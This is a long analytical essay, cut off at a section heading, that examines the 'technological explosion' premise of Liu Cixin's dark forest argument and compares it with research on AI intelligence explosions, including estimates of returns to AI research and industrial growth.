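# The technological explosion premise and its parallel to AI takeoff

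## What the technological explosion premise claims

The technological explosion is a premise of the dark forest argument, which the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin put forward in *The Dark Forest* (2008). A technological explosion is a rise in a civilization's technology that is very fast on the timescale of the universe. If such explosions happen, a civilization that looks primitive to a distant neighbour may become dangerous before the neighbour can see the change and respond. People who study AI have a similar debate about whether AI systems that improve AI could put their owners so far ahead, so quickly, that nobody else has time to react.

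Liu's argument is also an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a universe with so many planets shows no sign of other civilizations. His answer is that they exist but keep quiet. The setting is fictional, but scholars have taken the reasoning seriously enough to model it. For instance, *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) treats the trilogy's "cosmic sociology" as a set of games, including one of deterrence and one of first contact.

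### The argument in outline

In *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, Liu (2015) has the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie give two axioms to Luo Ji, an astronomer turned sociologist: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant. She says he will also need two concepts, chains of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining them. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, describes a chain of suspicion in which civilization A cannot tell whether B is benevolent, whether B thinks A is benevolent, what B thinks A thinks of B, and so on. The technological explosion means that A is not safe even if B is weak now, since B may soon be strong. Luo Ji concludes that a civilization should hide and should destroy any other it finds, because it can trust none of them and any of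 them may become lethal.

The two axioms alone create at most a pressure towards conflict. *Dark Forest Theory*, an online essay that rebuilds the argument in game theory and checks its proofs by computer, gives four ways in which civilizations could put survival first, compete for finite matter and still live in peace. They might be able to verify each other's intentions. Some power might enforce treaties. Defence might beat attack so reliably that a first strike seldom works. Or they might live close enough to deal with each other often, in which case the prospect of future dealings can sustain cooperation. Any stronger conclusion depends on added conditions. The essay counts five, including the technological explosion.

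### Why the argument needs leaps

A civilization that can destroy planets has no pressing reason to attack a neighbour that has only just built a radio. This is true even if the stronger civilization wants to survive, expects to compete for matter some day, and does not know what the weaker one intends, because the weaker one has no weapons that threaten it. The stronger civilization could leave its neighbour alone, keep watching, and act only if the neighbour came near the threat threshold, the capability at which it could do the stronger civilization serious harm.

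If a weaker civilization can leap from radio to planet-killing weapons between one observation and the next, a stronger one can't protect itself by watching. It has to treat the weaker civilization as a potential "ticking time bomb", in the words of Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism*.

*Dark Forest Theory* puts the same point as a probability. Let p be the chance that the neighbour is hostile today, and γ the chance that a neighbour who is not hostile today grows into a lethal threat before anyone can check. The total threat is then

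π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ).

If p is 1 in 100 and γ is 1 in 5, π is about 21%, and nearly all of that comes from concern about what the neighbour may become. If γ is zero, π is 1%.

It is hard to say how much this would change anyone's behaviour, but a simulation in the same essay gives a rough idea. Small civilizations arise at random places, grow on whatever resources they can reach, and use the essay's formulas to decide whether to strike. Occasionally, one civilization's capability jumps fivefold. Non-hostile civilizations struck a median of 36% of the neighbours they found with these jumps, and 18% without them. Ordinary growth was therefore enough to cause many strikes, which stopped entirely only when every civilization had the same unchanging capability. The simulation's settings are invented, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that a strike takes almost nothing from the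 attacker. When it took a hundred times as much, the share fell to about 1%.

Universe Today reads the premise differently. Warships take so long to cross interstellar space that the target gains decades or centuries of progress while the fleet's technology stays as it was at launch. A fearful civilization would therefore see little point in sending a fleet. On this reading, technological growth protects weaker civilizations, and civilizations should keep quiet and leave others alone, at least if the only available weapon is as slow as a fleet.

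### Signal delay

Signal delay is the time light takes to travel between two civilizations. An astronomer on Earth sees a star 50 light-years away as it was 50 years ago, and an observer there sees Earth as it was 50 years ago. Sending a question and receiving an answer would take a century. In Liu's story, Luo Ji tests the argument by broadcasting the position of a star 50 light-years away to find out whether someone unknown will destroy it, and then goes into hibernation. Even if the star were destroyed at once, Earth would not see it happen for another 50 years.

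*Dark Forest Theory* defines a technological explosion as growth within a time far shorter than a communication cycle, which is the time it takes to send a message and receive a reply. An attacker who waits to see the leap before launching a weapon takes even longer to respond, because the weapon must also cross the distance the message travels.

How sudden a leap seems also depends on how fast time passes for the observer. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers vessels moving so close to light speed that a year in the galaxy lasts less than an hour on board. For the crew, a neighbour's century of progress takes about four days. The paper treats this exposure to the sudden rise of enemies as a strong motive for hiding, or for the "Berserker" strategy of sending out probes to destroy possible rivals before they become a threat. Time presumably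 passes at a more ordinary rate for most civilizations, but the case shows that a leap need not be fast by human standards to take another civilization by surprise.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity's doubling time stays constant. Growing by a factor F takes log₂ F doublings, so the time needed is log₂ F multiplied by the doubling time. If a civilization's capability doubles every 10 years, a 32-fold rise takes five doublings, or 50 years, and a thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, or about a century. An observer 50 light-years away sees such a civilization as it was 50 years ago, so its capability today would be 32 times what the observer sees.

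In hyperbolic growth, the proportional growth rate rises with size. A simple case is dx/dt = kx², where x is capability and k is a constant. The proportional growth rate is kx, so it doubles whenever x doubles, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 5 and the one after that 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20 years.

| Rise in capability | Exponential, doubling every 10 years | Hyperbolic, first doubling in 10 years |
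|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 years | 10 years |
| 4-fold | 20 years | 15 years |
| 32-fold | 50 years | 19.4 years |
| 1,024-fold | 100 years | just under 20 years |

The two curves look alike at first and then diverge abruptly. In the hyperbolic case, the whole thousandfold rise finishes 30 years before light from its beginning reaches an observer 50 light-years away. Taken literally, the equation reaches infinity in year 20. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so any real process has to leave the curve at some point, and how high it gets before then matters a great deal.

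*Dark Forest Theory* instead models growth as exponential with an added random term. The random term matters more than the exponential because a neighbour who knew the rate could forecast smooth growth, however fast, and plan for it, but could not plan for a surprise in the same way. If the random term has no upper limit, even the most backward civilization has some chance of crossing the threat threshold within one exchange of messages.

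That chance may be tiny. The essay shows that, for a random term with mean zero and variance σ², the chance is at most σ²/c², where c is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the neighbour's expected capability falls short of the lethal level. With a thousandfold shortfall, c is about 6.9, and if σ² is 1, the chance is at most about 2%. "A leap is possible" is a much weaker claim than "a leap is likely", and the novel's reasoning gets much of its force from treating the two as the same.

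### The corresponding terms in AI

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. Each improvement helps produce the next, so growth could become hyperbolic if improvements don't get harder to find too quickly.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long the transition takes, and a slow takeoff can reach the same level as a fast one.

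An intelligence explosion is one possible cause of a technological explosion. Liu's premise covers everything a civilization can build, including weapons, and does not specify a cause. Better AI would also have to lead to better physical technology before it could alarm a civilization in another star system.

### Three claims that often travel together

The term "technological explosion" makes it easy to accept three claims at once, though each needs its own support. The claims are that technological leaps happen, that they happen too fast for a neighbour to respond, and that they therefore justify attack.

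Whether a technological leap surprises other civilizations depends on their distance as well as on the growth curve. Suppose a civilization multiplied its capability a thousandfold in a century, which would be a leap by any cosmic standard. A neighbour five light-years away would see this growth with a five-year lag, so it would see most of the rise before it was complete. A neighbour 500 light-years away would not see the growth start until four centuries after it had ended.

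Even if a civilization's technology can leap ahead faster than others can respond, that alone does not determine what the others should do. *Dark Forest Theory* counts future strength as a threat, but acknowledges that this assumes a civilization that becomes able to destroy another also becomes willing to. The essay also distinguishes hiding from striking. Hiding follows from fairly weak conditions: some civilizations are hostile, broadcasting makes detection more likely, and extinction is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of contact. Once two civilizations have located each other, striking is the safer choice only when strikes usually succeed.

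Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, makes nearly the same distinction. Earlier science fiction writers such as David Brin imagined civilizations hiding from one or a few killers, which Smith thinks makes good sense. He objects to Liu's further claim that becoming a killer is the rational course for everyone.

Third parties further complicate the decision to strike. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines sixteen treatments of whether to strike a civilization one has located, and finds that ten of them assume a known set of players. But no civilization can be sure it has found all the others, and an unseen one might punish the attacker, help it, or strike the target itself. Dam proves that, given an even chance that an unseen party acts, an argument for striking first fails if it assumes nothing about such parties, unless the attacker knows that every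 other course would destroy it. One can therefore fully accept technological leaps and still think Liu's hunters are making a mistake.

Three views of the premise compete. Liu holds that any civilization, however primitive, may become a threat. A second view, from AI research, is that technology grows explosively once AI does the work of improving it, which would give the premise a mechanism. The opposing view is that growth stays gradual, even with capable AI. The views differ on how fast growth must be to outrun a response across light-years, whether growth has ever been that fast, whether anyone would find a neighbour before its technology leaps ahead, and whether expecting such a leap is a reason to strike first. Rival AI developers face versions of the same four questions, but they are close enough together that the speed of light doesn't meaningfully delay a response.

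## The case that any civilization may become a threat

Liu gives the full argument for the premise in a conversation late in *The Dark Forest*. Someone unknown has destroyed the star whose position Luo Ji broadcast, which convinces him that his theory is right. He walks out into the dark with Shi Qiang, the policeman who once guarded him, and explains it. The hardest part to accept is that a strong civilization should fear a weak one. In paraphrase, his argument goes like this:

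1. Life on Earth is billions of years old and human civilization about five thousand, but modern technology took only about three hundred years. On the timescale of the universe, that is an explosion.
2. Every civilization has the potential for such a leap, and something inside or outside it can set the leap off.
3. Nothing suggests that humanity's leap was the fastest. Others may be more sudden.
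4. Once a weak civilization knows that a strong one exists, each has reason to suspect the other. If the weak one then leaps ahead, it becomes the stronger of the two.
5. Contact may itself cause the leap, through what the weak civilization learns from it.
6. A weak civilization that knows about you is therefore a serious danger, however young it is.

Luo Ji concludes that neither talking nor keeping quiet will make the strong civilization safe, so it has to destroy the weak one.

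LitCharts' *Dark Forest Theory Term Analysis* quotes the famous passage in which every civilization is an armed hunter who shoots whatever he meets, including "a delicate infant". LitCharts' own explanation of the theory cites scarce resources and failed communication but leaves out technological leaps. Without the possibility of such leaps, civilizations would have no pressing reason to destroy one that is still weak.

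### How much support the steps have

Only the claim about Earth's history describes something that has happened. Its dates are about right. Life on Earth is at least 3.5 billion years old, and 300 years is less than a ten-millionth of that. But 300 years is 6% of the five thousand years of human civilization, which makes the change seem much less explosive. For a neighbouring civilization, the time it needs to respond matters more than either fraction.

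Humanity's technological leap is also still far from threatening any other star system. It has produced nuclear weapons and a few probes that are leaving the Solar System, but the fastest probe, Voyager 1, would need about 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. This is the only such leap anyone has observed, so Luo Ji has to assume that the growth continues.

The claim that every civilization has the same potential for technological leaps is an analogy from one case, humanity. Astronomers often assume that Earth isn't special, which is called the Copernican principle. If that's right, what happened here should happen elsewhere too. But only a civilization with some technology can ask about technological leaps, so humanity's history would look the same whether leaps happen to nearly every civilization or to one in a million.

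Liu's own fictional universe is a problem for the analogy. In *The Three-Body Problem*, the first novel of the trilogy, an official of the Trisolarans, the aliens who plan to invade Earth, says that about two hundred civilizations have risen on their planet and that none of them accelerated technologically as humanity did. Luo Ji could reply that they had the potential but their planet's chaotic climate held them back. Even if that is true, a potential that about two hundred civilizations in a row failed to realize is not much of a threat.

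"Nothing suggests that humanity's leap was the fastest" is a stronger argument than it sounds. If growth rates vary and humanity is a random draw from n civilizations, the chance that it is the fastest is 1/n. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) cites an estimate that the Milky Way has around 36 civilizations able to communicate (Westby and Conselice, 2020). With 36 civilizations, the chance is under 3%, so at least one other has very probably grown faster. But by the same reasoning, any particular neighbour is as likely to have been slower than humanity as faster. The argument also doesn't show how much faster another civilization was, since one that needed 290 years would still count as faster.

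Everything after that is possibility. A weak civilization may leap, contact may be what sets it off, and the result may be hostile.

A defender of Luo Ji can accept all of this, because the argument works even if most civilizations never leap, as long as the strong civilization can't tell which ones will. In Zhang's account, Luo Ji holds that capability gaps between civilizations are likely to be enormous and unpredictable. One unforeseen leap could be fatal, so even a small chance of it deserves attention. I think this is the best version of the case, but it still requires some estimate of the chance. Attacking and doing nothing both carry some risk of extinction, and knowing that a leap is possible isn't enough to determine which risk is larger.

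### Could contact set off a leap?

The suggestion that contact might trigger a technological explosion has the least support. If the weaker civilization merely detects a signal, it learns that someone exists in a certain direction and has a transmitter of at least a certain power. It must already have radio to detect the signal, so it doesn't learn how to build one.

A deliberate message can carry more, but the best-known human one, the Arecibo message, contained little that an engineer could use. Astronomers sent it towards a star cluster in 1974. It was 1,679 binary digits long, or about 210 bytes, and nearly all of it described the senders. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XVI* lists its contents, which include the numbers one to ten, the atomic numbers of five elements, the chemistry of DNA, a human figure, Earth's population, a diagram of the Solar System and a picture of the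 telescope with its dimensions.

Detecting another civilization could still help by proving that a technology is possible. In 1945, the United States showed every other government that an atomic bomb would work. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, but its spies had also obtained American designs, so it's hard to say how much knowing that a bomb would work contributed. A civilization would learn much more from seeing someone destroy a star than from detecting a radio signal, which proves only that radio works.

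Detecting a powerful neighbour could also motivate a civilization to devote its resources to weapons and spaceflight. But Zhang recounts that in Liu's story, news of the coming invasion first leads to militarism, environmental damage and a shrinking population, and technology flourishes only after new governments stop putting survival above everything else.

A message could even weaken its recipient. Naudé raises the possibility that a hostile civilization would broadcast computer code that takes over the recipient's machines, or instructions for building a disguised bomb.

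A strong civilization can avoid teaching its neighbours anything by staying silent. The risk that contact could spark a technological explosion is therefore a reason to hide, but not to destroy a neighbour that hasn't noticed anyone. That neighbour would learn far more from a failed attack than it could from a radio signal. It is dangerous only if it might advance explosively without outside help.

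### The Trisolaran block on science

The fear of a technological leap drives the trilogy's plot long before Luo Ji explains it. The Trisolarans live about four light-years away, on a planet whose three suns repeatedly destroy their civilizations, and they want Earth. Their technology is far ahead of humanity's, but their fleet will take about four centuries to arrive. Strange Horizons calls this delay a great jumping-off point for the second novel.

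The fleet's four-century voyage will take longer than humanity's entire technological explosion has. The Trisolaran official points out that each stage of human history was shorter than the one before: a few thousand years from farming to industry, about two hundred from industry to the atomic age, and a few decades from there to computers. If that continues, humans will be primitive compared with the Trisolarans when the fleet sets out but will have surpassed them by the time it arrives.

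The Trisolarans respond by sabotaging humanity's technological growth. They turn protons into tiny computers, called sophons, and send them ahead at nearly the speed of light to corrupt the results of particle accelerators. Human physicists can no longer learn anything new about the basic structure of matter, and engineers can only refine what existing theory allows. Two centuries later, humanity is confident in its huge space fleet, but the block has worked, and a single Trisolaran probe destroys almost the entire fleet.

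Luo Ji's argument leaves out the option of slowing a neighbour down. The Trisolarans can do this because their sophons reach Earth centuries before their fleet, and because human sympathizers have told them a great deal about Earth. A civilization that knows its neighbour only as a faint signal would have neither advantage.

Humanity eventually becomes lethal without a technological leap or ever catching up with the Trisolarans. Luo Ji threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, which would expose both worlds to whoever is destroying stars. The threat deters the Trisolarans for decades. When they attack, humans on a distant ship send the broadcast, and another civilization destroys Trisolaris.

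Within the story, this is arguably a better reason to fear weak civilizations than the technological explosion is. But it can't help establish the dark forest argument, because it works only if the universe is already full of civilizations that attack any others they find.

### Earlier versions of the fear

In his 1983 essay *The Great Silence*, the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin described a "Deadly Probes" scenario, in which self-copying machines roam the galaxy and kill new civilizations "shortly after discovering radio" (quoted in Universe Today). The victims are about as weak as a detectable civilization can be. But the scenario requires only one civilization to build such machines, for whatever reason. Universe Today objects that a fleet of killer robots should be noticeable, but nobody has observed one.

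*The Killing Star*, a 1995 novel by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski, comes closer to Liu's reasoning. As Universe Today summarizes it, a species will value its own survival above that of any other, and a species that has achieved spaceflight must be somewhat aggressive. Each species can work this out about the others and can guess that the others have worked it out too. This is very nearly the chain of suspicion, but the argument concerns species that have already reached space. Liu extends it to species that have barely begun to develop technology, reasoning that they may advance.

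Liu himself is more cautious than his character. In his postscript to the American edition of *The Three-Body Problem*, quoted in Discover, he recalls how people arrived on other continents and destroyed the civilizations they found there. He advises humanity to be vigilant and ready to assume the worst of anyone beyond the Solar System. His example of the strong destroying the weak gives the weak a good reason to hide, but it isn't evidence that they endanger the strong.

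### Yu's and Naudé's restatements

Yu's *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), an early scholarly treatment of the argument, emphasizes differences in technological level and reduces Liu's rule to concealment only. If levels differ enormously and a civilization doesn't know where it ranks, it has reason to hide even if nobody's technology ever advances suddenly. It also has reason not to attack, since an attack might reveal it to someone stronger.

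Naudé, an economist, takes his two premises from Yu: the suspicion chain and the "technology explosion threat". The second covers both a civilization that is already superior and one that may become superior later. It would be clearer to separate these cases, because the first civilization threatens Earth now, whereas the second threatens whoever is currently ahead of it.

Naudé expects AI on Earth to become able to improve itself, leading to the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. This would happen so quickly that superintelligence would seem to appear without warning. If Earth is typical, the same thing happens elsewhere, and some civilizations may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Any advanced civilization humans meet is therefore likely to be an artificial superintelligence.

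This argument mostly makes old civilizations more frightening, but Luo Ji has to show that young ones are a threat too. If AI can improve itself that quickly, a civilization with radio and early computers might be close to a technological leap. Luo Ji would then have a cause for the leap, where he now has only an analogy with Earth. His case would depend on whether AI really develops this way, which Naudé assumes for what he calls a thought experiment.

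His model of first contact shows how a possible technological leap can give one civilization a reason to attack another. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and a civilization near the star Proxima Centauri that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike is worth −1 to Earth and a positive amount, v, to the attacker, because it averts a future attack by Earth. Every other outcome is worth 0 to both sides. The listener therefore strikes if it hears a broadcast, so Earth does better to stay silent.

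Earth can't attack Proxima Centauri today, so v is positive only because Earth might become able to. If striking reduced the attacker's payoff by k, the attacker would strike only when v > k. Naudé in effect sets k to zero and gives peaceful contact no value. With those payoffs, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a future threat is enough to justify destroying Earth, so the result is not evidence that a technological leap is likely.

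Naudé also reports an objection from Gale and colleagues (2020), who argue that superintelligences may not see one another as threats or resources, and may prefer to cooperate or keep apart. In their view, humans expect rivalry because evolution shaped them that way. If they are right, AI could make technological leaps more likely but less dangerous to neighbouring civilizations.

He advises humanity to speed up AI development and keep the economy growing, to narrow the gap with any older civilization. He also repeats a warning from Baum and colleagues (2011) that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, in case someone attacks to stop it from becoming a threat. The two recommendations are awkward to combine, because a civilization that follows the advice on growth becomes the kind of neighbour Luo Ji fears and would have to hide how fast it was growing as well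 as where it was.

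## The case that AI could make technology grow explosively

Some AI researchers and philosophers think the kind of leap Luo Ji fears could come from machines that do research, including the research that produces better machines.

### Good's argument

The classic version of this idea is I. J. Good's, from 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, quote the passage, which comes to this:

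1. Suppose that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine does it better than any human.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine can design a better one still, and so on.
5. Machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

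In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good leaves the fourth step implicit. The conclusion depends on this step, which can fail even if each machine does design a better one. Suppose the first redesign improves capability by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they raise capability by only about 21%. An explosion requires the improvements to stay large as the easy ones run out, and Good gives no reason to expect that.

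### What cognitive work returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, made this gap the subject of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how large the returns are when cognitive work is reinvested in producing better minds. A nuclear pile has a similar feedback loop, and its reaction grows if each fission sets off more than one further fission on average but dies out if it sets off fewer. Finding a feedback loop in AI research therefore tells us little about whether growth will be explosive until someone measures how strong the loop is.

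Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and natural selection produced that difference without any obvious slowdown, which suggested to him that returns on better brains don't fall off steeply. This evidence is indirect at best, because producing cleverer apes didn't make natural selection work any better. It may show something about how hard it is to find better minds, but not about what happens when those minds help find even better ones.

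Much of the later work comes from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world. Its researchers try to measure the returns directly, using records of how much research it has taken to improve software and chips.

### Three loops with different delays

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could improve AI. AI systems could develop better software, which includes training methods, data and anything else that gets more out of existing chips. They could also design better chips, or run the robots that build chip factories so that more chips can be produced.

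The authors measure all three in effective compute, which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The chances below apply if AI has taken over all the relevant work and neither regulation nor war interferes.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less to adjust an existing one | About 50% | About 10¹²-fold |
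| Chip technology | Many months to change factories and print a new stock of chips | About 65% | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth, and a further 10⁹-fold with all the Sun's output |

The loops reinforce one another. Software and chip technology together have about a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three together about 90%.

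In recent years, a thousandfold rise in effective compute has brought roughly one jump in ability like the one from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, better software alone could bring about four more such jumps.

The ceilings are much less certain than the delays. For software, the authors suppose that training the first AI to match top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in growing up. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore gain five of the twelve orders of magnitude. The other seven are their guess at how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency, and they are very uncertain about it.

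The loop with the shortest delay is also the least likely to accelerate by itself, so an explosion could start slowly and still become very fast. In the authors' gradual scenario, software and chip design are too weak to speed up progress, and AI improves at about its 2020–2024 pace while robots build factories. Growth then accelerates until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. The two other scenarios they find plausible begin with a rapid burst of software progress, which either slows after about a thousandfold gain or continues past a millionfold.

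### A model of the software loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to show what determines whether the software loop speeds up. In the model, a fixed amount of hardware initially runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of ideas make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

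The second doubling is harder because the easy ideas are gone. If it takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them, and if the third doubling takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued without limit, the whole series of doublings would end eight months after it began.

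The returns parameter, r, expresses the difference in a single number. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

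The table applies the formula to a first doubling of one month, the starting pace Eth and Davidson use for illustration. They work through the cases of 0.7 and, in effect, 3.

| r | First five doublings, in days | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | About 4.5 years |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | About 10 months |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | About 6 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | Under 3 months |

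Even in the slowing case, efficiency rises quickly at first, by about 30-fold in the first ten months when r is 0.7. Eth and Davidson compare this to the yearly improvement of the best AI systems when they wrote, including the gains from all the growth in hardware.

The value of r matters far more over a long run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software has room to improve by twelve orders of magnitude in total, which is about 40 doublings. Those doublings would take about nine months at a constant r of 1.2 and about 35,000 years at a constant r of 0.7.

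### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Across computer algorithms, for example, efficiency on large problems rose by a median of 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates, a crude stand-in for research effort, grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, an estimate that Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat with particular caution.

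They put more weight on figures from Epoch, an institute that tracks trends in AI. For computer vision, Epoch's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

Eth and Davidson first raise these figures to between about 1 and 4 because efficiency measurements miss improvements such as new abilities. They then lower the result to between about 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, whereas the model holds hardware fixed. Davidson and colleagues report a related Forethought estimate by Davidson and Houlden (2025) of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Both ranges include the threshold of 1, which is why Davidson and colleagues give the software loop only about even odds.

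More recent estimates of r are somewhat higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on an analysis by Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

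Eth and Davidson are among the paper's 22 authors, so this isn't an independent confirmation. The range from 1.2 to 1.9 covers only the central estimates, and the uncertainty around each is substantial. Chan and colleagues describe the data as limited and the models as stylized, and they think AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would start an explosion. Still, an r above 1 now looks somewhat more likely than not, at least if computing power for experiments doesn't become the limit.

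### How abrupt the growth could be

Whether hyperbolic growth is possible depends partly on how long each round of improvement takes. Ord calls this the generation time, and he objects that the usual equations leave it out by treating improvement as continuous. Suppose an AI with capability x builds a successor with capability x + x². Starting from 1, successive generations have capabilities of 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each generation takes three months, capability reaches about 3.3 million in 15 months, but it is finite after any number of generations. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity within the first three months.

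Ord proves that stepwise growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Some shrinkage is plausible. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers who had made training 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to cut each run to a third of its length and the rest to make the model ten times as large. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep shortening the generation time indefinitely. He expects the most explosive kind of growth to be faster than exponential only until the generation time can't get any shorter.

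If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time, literally infinite growth is less likely, but a leap in technology is almost as likely. A minimum of a few weeks or months could give a rival AI company time to notice what was happening, but it would make almost no difference to an observer 50 light-years away.

Davidson and colleagues also ask how fast physics and known techniques would allow progress to become. They suggest that effective compute might double in about a day, 100 times as fast as in recent years, but they don't offer this as a forecast.

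Ord observes that the models behind all these figures track how efficiently AI can do a given amount of research, so the explosion they describe is in the supply of labour. A thousandfold gain means a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability. Ord regards this as something like a lower bound, because the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But the models don't cover Good's original claim that machines would become far more intelligent than people.

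### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that better AI would very quickly lead to other inventions, even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate.

They start by comparing two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The effort that AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year when they wrote, because the cost of running a model of given ability fell tenfold each year while the computing power available to run models grew 2.5-fold. This makes little difference to science while AI contributes only a small part of total research effort. Once AI's contribution matches that of human researchers, it makes up most of the total within a year or so, and total research effort then grows at nearly the AI rate.

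Technology advances less than proportionally with research effort, because discoveries get harder to make as a field advances and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, or slightly less than double each year, to produce the progress that would take a century at the recent rate.

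Their conservative scenario far exceeds this. They assume that training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, that no software feedback loop appears, and that other improvements slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In their model, this compresses more than 300 years of progress, the length of the whole leap Luo Ji describes, into ten years.

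Research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase from about 1,000-fold (their first figure, rounded up) to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario still exceeds that a thousand times over. They add that mathematics and computer science can keep progressing while slower fields are held up, and that with so much labour available, researchers could plan each experiment very carefully and learn far more from it. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. However, the factor of ten for physical limits is an assumption, and people who expect gradual growth think such bottlenecks would slow research much more.

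If the forecast is right, weapons development would speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, which would put the first atomic bomb test about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. But nobody knows how many centuries' worth of progress it would take to get from nuclear missiles to a weapon that could reach another star system.

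### The industrial explosion

A civilization could also know how to build an interstellar weapon without being able to build one. Software can improve without new factories, but most ways of harming a distant planet would need energy and matter that only a larger industry could supply.

Today, people have to build, run and repair machines, so adding machines without adding workers soon stops raising output. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this limit to disappear if AI can control robots as skilled as human workers. The robots could mine materials, build power stations and factories, and make more robots, so output could keep doubling for as long as energy and materials lasted. They call this an industrial explosion and expect it to start fairly gradually, because humans would have to help build the first capable robots.

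They estimate from current rates of manufacturing that output could double every few years, or even every few months. At peak growth, it might double in days or weeks, because some living things multiply that quickly. Davidson and colleagues give the example of fruit flies: a pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, which is roughly one doubling a day. Fruit flies show that physical systems can copy themselves this fast, but they start from food that other organisms have made, while a factory has to start from ore.

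There is much room for such growth. Humanity's energy use is about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Earth receives about one part in two billion of what the Sun emits. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's entire output would take about 44 doublings, or 44 years at one doubling a year. Doubling times of days could hardly last through all 44 doublings, since moving material between planets takes months with present rockets.

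A rough calculation shows how much industry matters to the dark forest argument. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs released about 4 × 10²³ joules, by a common estimate. Accelerating a projectile to hit another planet with that much energy would take nearly 700 years of humanity's current energy output, even if none were wasted. After ten doublings of output, it would take about eight months. At one doubling a year, a civilization could go from being unable to launch such an attack to being able to in about a decade, provided it had also worked out how.

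Some weapons would need far less. A self-copying probe, like those in Brin's scenario, could be small at launch and gather energy and matter at its destination. A civilization would need very advanced technology to build one, but little industry beyond what it already had.

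## The case that growth stays gradual

Many people who expect AI to transform the world still think the change will come in steps that others can see. The economist Robin Hanson argued this against Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities.

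### Many small innovations

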